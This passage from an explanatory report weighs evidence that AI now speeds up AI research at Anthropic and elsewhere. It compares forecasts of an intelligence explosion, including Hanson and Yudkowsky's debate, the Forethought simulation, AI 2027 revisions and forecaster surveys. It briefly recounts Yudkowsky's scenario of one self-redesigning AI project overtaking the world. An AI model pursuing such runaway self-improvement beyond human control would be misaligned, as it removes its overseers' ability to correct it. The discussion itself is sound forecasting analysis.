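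Most participants used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than today's models, so the trial is poor evidence about current productivity, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. METR (2026) cited the unreliability of self-reports when it criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which also had a small sample and counted a missing answer as a "no".

Repeating the trial has become harder. METR (2026) began a larger study in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, whom it paid $50 an hour. As more programmers adopted AI agents, METR had trouble recruiting and keeping participants. The people who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to work without it, so a study that loses them will underestimate the benefit.

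### Do Google DeepMind and OpenAI see the same acceleration?

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. Its evidence included a survey of 12 senior staff and an index of Gemini models' results on 92 tests. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards, about 1.3 times as fast, but the difference was not statistically significant.

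That result is compatible with the low end of METR's range. With only about half a year of data after April, DeepMind could easily miss a modest acceleration. The companies also used different tests and different starting dates. If DeepMind's progress had already sped up in late 2025, its earlier period would include some of the faster growth, which would make the later change look smaller.

DeepMind and Anthropic may also really differ. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above DeepMind's trend, which the company attributed to greater investment and more compute. By contrast, METR's explanation for Anthropic excludes faster growth in training compute and gives most of the credit to AI.

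Google's leaders have sounded more enthusiastic than DeepMind's report. Around the time it came out, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting to move towards recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to build their successors. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

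AI can be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. For example, if ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed to 80 per cent of its old pace without AI. If AI made up the difference, it would account for a fifth of all progress, but progress would be no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu also spoke several weeks after the report, perhaps about newer models, so the remark doesn't show that the report was wrong.

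OpenAI's figures also suggest a smaller acceleration than Anthropic's. iXBT reports that OpenAI's progress on its internal version of the ECI has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. This is about 1.2 times as fast, although the figures come from different versions of the index and cover overlapping periods. By October, agents at OpenAI did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5 earlier. With agents used this heavily, OpenAI's pace should have risen more if agents alone had doubled Anthropic's.

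OpenAI's average includes months when its researchers used agents much less, so it may hide a recent acceleration. Even so, the figures from OpenAI and DeepMind are close to METR's estimate of 1.4 for models from all developers. The industry as a whole has probably sped up less than Anthropic has, and part of Anthropic's doubling may have come from catching up.

### Obstacles in the next 12 months

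METR also looked for obstacles to further progress at Anthropic. It saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would be a significant obstacle in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this finding because its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information. Anthropic redacted most of the details. METR still sees a significant risk that more capable models will accelerate progress further.

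Tadepalli suggests that METR saw no shortage of compute for experiments because Anthropic can give its researchers more chips when they need them. One researcher METR interviewed said that code no longer held them up, only ideas and compute. Compute could therefore still become an obstacle if Anthropic had a fixed number of chips.

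## How fast do forecasters expect progress to become?

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. Forecasts of what comes next range from slow change over decades to AI that far surpasses people within a year or two. Much of this disagreement predates today's AI systems.

### One project or the whole economy?

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how fast AI progress would become on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a sudden change. He thought an AI that could redesign itself would use each improvement to find the next, so a single project could quickly overtake the rest of the world. His evidence included human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain led to vastly greater abilities.

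Hanson thought that AI would improve through many small advances and a large store of knowledge. Companies would sell these to one another and copy them, so no project would get far ahead. He still thought growth could be fast. He had pointed out that farming and industry each sped up economic growth enormously, and that another change of that size would make the world economy double within weeks or months instead of about 15 years. The main disagreement was over whether such growth would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

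Later writers argued more about speed. In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that an intelligence explosion could take years or months, but also days or seconds. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected a slower change, proposed a testable definition of "slow", in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even that would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

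So far, events fit Hanson's picture better. Several companies have models of similar ability, and AI earned them billions of dollars before it could do most jobs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) puts Chinese models about four months behind the leaders on the ECI, though the real gap may be larger. But Yudkowsky's forecast was mainly about what happens once AI can do the research itself, so it hasn't been fully tested.

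### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden's Forethought report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, tries to estimate how fast progress could become. In its scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. The company's stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks. The results depend mainly on three numbers.

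The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes as soon as the company starts using these AIs. Davidson and Houlden compared several estimates of it.

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers guess the total gain | 10 times |
| The same researchers guess each source of gain separately | 28 times |
| Researchers guess how much less compute would slow them down | 21 times |
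| A simple economic model | 15 times |
| An analysis of AI that automates only coding | 5 times |

In the economic model, adding researchers speeds up progress less than making them think faster, because extra researchers get in one another's way. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Making each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 30^0.5, or 5.5, so progress becomes 15 times as fast overall. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 instead, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements. Their range is 2 to 32, and every doubling within it is equally likely, so a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

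They started from an estimate of 1.4 for r, the returns to research effort, in image recognition. They doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, then raised it to about 4 to account for improvements made after pretraining. Their adjustments for fixed hardware reduced it to 1.7. Finally, they cut it to 1.2, assuming that returns shrink steadily as software nears its limit and that software will be three orders of magnitude closer to that limit by 2030. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6.

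For the distance to the limit, they assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10²⁸ operations, against 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. That leaves roughly four orders of magnitude before software learns as efficiently as a person, with a range of two to six. They then allowed another 4 to 10 for surpassing the brain by multiplying guesses about several possible gains:

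- 10 to 100,000 times from learning from more data than a person meets in a lifetime
- 3 to 300 times from better teaching material
- 3 to 100 times from escaping the brain's physical constraints
- 3 to 30 times from a fundamentally better learning method
- 3 to 10 times each from more relevant data, from building on the differences between people and from better coordination

Multiplied together, the high guesses give about 14 orders of magnitude, which Davidson and Houlden cut to 10 in case they had counted some gains twice. Their total estimate is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The effective compute used to develop AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

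Each run of the simulation then works like this:

1. The computer draws a value for each number at random from its range.
2. It divides three months, the assumed recent doubling time of software, by the initial speed-up. With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days.
3. It multiplies the length of each doubling by 2^(p(1/r − 1)) to get the length of the next. The number p, with a median of 0.3, measures how much extra researchers speed up progress.
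4. After each doubling, it lowers r by a fixed amount, so that r reaches zero at the limit.

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the last. Once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit, r falls below 1 and progress starts to slow.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into a year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
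| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60 and 20 per cent and ask readers not to trust the exact numbers. They conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

The 60 per cent figure depends most on the initial speed-up. The report assumes that software has provided half of recent AI progress, so with fixed hardware, software must improve six times as fast as before to fit three years of progress into one. About 60 per cent of the range for the initial speed-up is above six. If the initial speed-up held steady for a year, the figure would be almost the same.

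The most extreme results depend more on the other numbers. Fitting ten years of progress into four months requires a 60-fold pace. No initial speed-up in the range is that large, so progress has to keep accelerating after full automation.

A variant of the simulation introduces AI's help gradually over five years. This barely changes the chance of fitting three years of progress into one, but the chance of fitting ten years into one rises to 32 per cent. Davidson and Houlden think this is because the variant uses a higher r and starts further from the limit.

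### Do the equations hide guesswork?

In comments on the report, one reader objected that the forecast looked far more rigorous than its evidence justified. Davidson and Houlden gave no reason, for example, why better teaching material couldn't make learning 3,000 or 3 million times as efficient, rather than at most 300. The reader worried that the simulation and standard economic equations would lead people to assume the evidence was strong.

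Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the report is long because it estimates each number in several ways. Equations make the assumptions clear and let other people try their own. Davidson also argued that the estimates are somewhat informative. Ten orders of magnitude is a large gain compared with past improvements in machine learning, and this is a reason to doubt that progress would keep accelerating for that long. But Davidson agreed that the limit is much more uncertain than the simulation assumes, and removed the word "exactly" from the report's description of what it forecasts.

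The reader's objection is right about the limit, but a wider range for the limit would mainly change the chance of extreme outcomes. The chance of three years of progress in one year is more sensitive to the initial speed-up, and estimates of that also rely heavily on guesses. If every value in the range for the initial speed-up were half as large, only about 35 per cent of the range would be above 6.

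### AI 2027 and its revisions

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at a leading company during 2027 and, by the end of that year, becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at nearly every mental task. This was faster than the authors' median forecasts. Forethought's model gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the AI 2027 authors' median estimate.

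The forecast starts with a list of increasingly capable systems. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each system to the next, then shortens that time according to how much AI would be helping. In the model, each doubling of AI's contribution takes about 0.7 times as long as the previous one.

They have since changed their forecasts several times.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
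| April 2025 | The model's median for automated coding is 2027 to 2028 |
| December 2025 | A new model puts it around the start of 2032, with Eli Lifland's estimates |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50 per cent chance of AI that can replace all human AI researchers before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect such AI in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |

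AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains the five-year delay in the December forecast. About two of those years came from expecting AI to help less before it could do all the coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns in software research, and an error in its code had exaggerated how much partly capable systems would help. Another year came from including the compute needed for experiments. Slower expected growth in staff and compute added about a year, and new estimates of other parameters added about another.

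An explosion is also less likely in the new model, which focuses on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. If only taste improves after full automation, each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20 per cent longer than the last in the median case, though the doublings get shorter in 38 per cent of the simulations.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecasts were getting earlier again by spring. In August, the group added a simple calculation based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, and guessed that the part above 1 was doubling every five months and that full automation of coding would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. On these assumptions, coding would be fully automated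 in May 2028.

METR's report on Anthropic prompted Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to revise their forecasts in November (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They calculate from the report that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, a speedup reached five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months before the revision, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this speedup by November below 4 per cent. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

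Most of their simple extrapolations have AI that can replace all human researchers arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated runs that match the 1.7 figure. That date deserves little weight, because those runs were very unlikely under the original model and may match for the wrong reasons. The forecast becomes later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

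The revision also depends heavily on how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI. The 1.7 figure uses METR's best guess of 80 per cent. With Tadepalli's estimate of 44 per cent, the figure would be about 1.3.

### Jack Clark's 60 per cent

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects full automation slightly later. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He thinks someone could demonstrate this with a smaller model within a year or two, but that it may be harder with the most advanced models because they are expensive and depend on many people's work.

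The argument relies on rapid gains across many tests of skills used in AI research. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9 to 64.4 per cent in 16 months.

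Clark accepts that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, but argues, much as Anthropic does, that most progress doesn't need them. An uncreative AI could therefore keep improving itself, though more slowly than a creative one.

Nearly all these tests have clear scores, unlike the shadow evaluation in which agents gave up on good ideas too soon. Clark's forecast is convincing if progress needs few judgements about whether to keep pursuing an idea. But it covers only when AI could do the work alone, not how fast progress would then be. Even if full automation arrives in 2028, progress could slow down afterwards if r is below 1.

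### The case for gradual change

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. AI can speed up invention, but organisations still have to reorganise their work, train people and learn from mistakes. Adoption is even slower in areas such as medicine, where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that high test scores can be a poor guide to usefulness, because tests leave out much of what makes a job difficult.

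The warning about tests applies to both the economy and AI research, but the argument about adoption is stronger for the economy. The leading AI companies already use their own models for research, so progress inside them could be rapid even if change is slow almost everywhere else.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam also doubts that a runaway explosion is near, because the feedback loop looks 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. In November, Naam added that OpenAI's agents had improved much more slowly on real work between June and October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict, as measured by the length of task they complete 80 per cent of the time.

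Other forecasters see a smaller gap between tests and real work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon on random tasks inside AI companies is a half to a third of its horizon on METR's tasks, and finds no sign that the difference is growing rapidly. Naam's estimates of the gap are much larger, but they are for a higher success rate, so the two don't directly contradict each other.

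### What panels of forecasters expect

In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting specialists and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects) how likely a threefold acceleration was before 2029. This meant a two-year period in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the specialists and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

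The forecasters then said how certain test results would change these answers. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18 per cent, while the specialists' would stay almost the same at 20.5. Success on day-long tasks would make little difference to either group's answers, since many forecasters already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would be much more sceptical.

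The groups disagreed most about the consequences. For events such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the superforecasters' median probabilities were all below 0.5 per cent, and the specialists' were all above 18 per cent. The groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The specialists generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI had matched people at most work, but many superforecasters doubted that even this would change energy use so quickly.

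The medians come from only 18 participants, so they could easily have been different. METR more recently found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, but that doesn't show that a threefold acceleration is close, because METR used a different measure and a later starting period, and looked at only one company.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did. The survey, from April and May 2026, asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

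All three groups expected AI to handle tasks of three to four hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, which Naam gives as about four hours. By that figure, AI had passed all three median forecasts more than seven months early.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasts of when AI would match people have varied widely. In 1988, Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given a 50 per cent chance by 2028 since 2001. Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 2050 in a 2020 study. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for AI doing every task and 2116 for AI automating every occupation.

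Forecasts for single years are easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on the measures they had forecast was about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. The scenario had a top score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best model scored 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

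A separate survey, which Epoch AI says roughly tracks the worldview behind AI 2027, had similar results. Respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 per cent. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

Greenblatt's forecast of a 1.15 to 1.3 times speed-up in 2026 was too low for Anthropic. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had already put the figure at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's report. Greenblatt's range may still fit the industry as a whole. METR estimates a speed-up of 1.4 times for all developers, and if AI caused 80 per cent of that acceleration too, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.3.

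Redwood Research's post on software tasks describes another underestimate. Its author had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on tasks that are easy to check as on METR's tasks, but now estimates it is about 20 times as long.

Some forecasts are still unresolved. Clark reports that Cotra thought AI might complete 100-hour tasks by the end of 2026, but METR can't reliably measure performance on tasks longer than 16 hours. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this was unlikely.

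### The forecasts compared

Some of these forecasts are compatible because they are about different things. Clark forecasts when AI could do research alone, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly forecast how fast the rest of society will change.

| Who | Expected speed-up | Premise that matters most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* | 60% chance of more than 3 years' progress in one | Full automation makes software progress about 8 times as fast | Software progress stays below 6 times its old pace in the year after full automation |
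| Chan and colleagues | Tenfold in about 17 months | r is about 1.4 after full automation | Software doublings take longer and longer after full automation |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces all human researchers in 2027, followed by rapid self-improvement | AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast | AI's research judgement stops improving, or better data show a much smaller effect |
| Clark | No figure; 60% chance of full automation by the end of 2028 | AI research is mostly engineering | AI does all the engineering but still can't choose good directions |
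| Greenblatt, before METR's report | 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | Large gains on individual tasks add little to overall progress | METR's finding at Anthropic, if AI caused most of the acceleration |
| Naam | Rapid progress, but no runaway | The feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak | Progress keeps accelerating without faster growth in staff or compute |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Large effects spread over decades | Organisations adopt new technology slowly | Most industries hand important work to AI within a few years |
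| Superforecasters in METR's pilot | 8% chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 | Automated research still meets practical obstacles | AI outperforms people on month-long, open-ended research projects |
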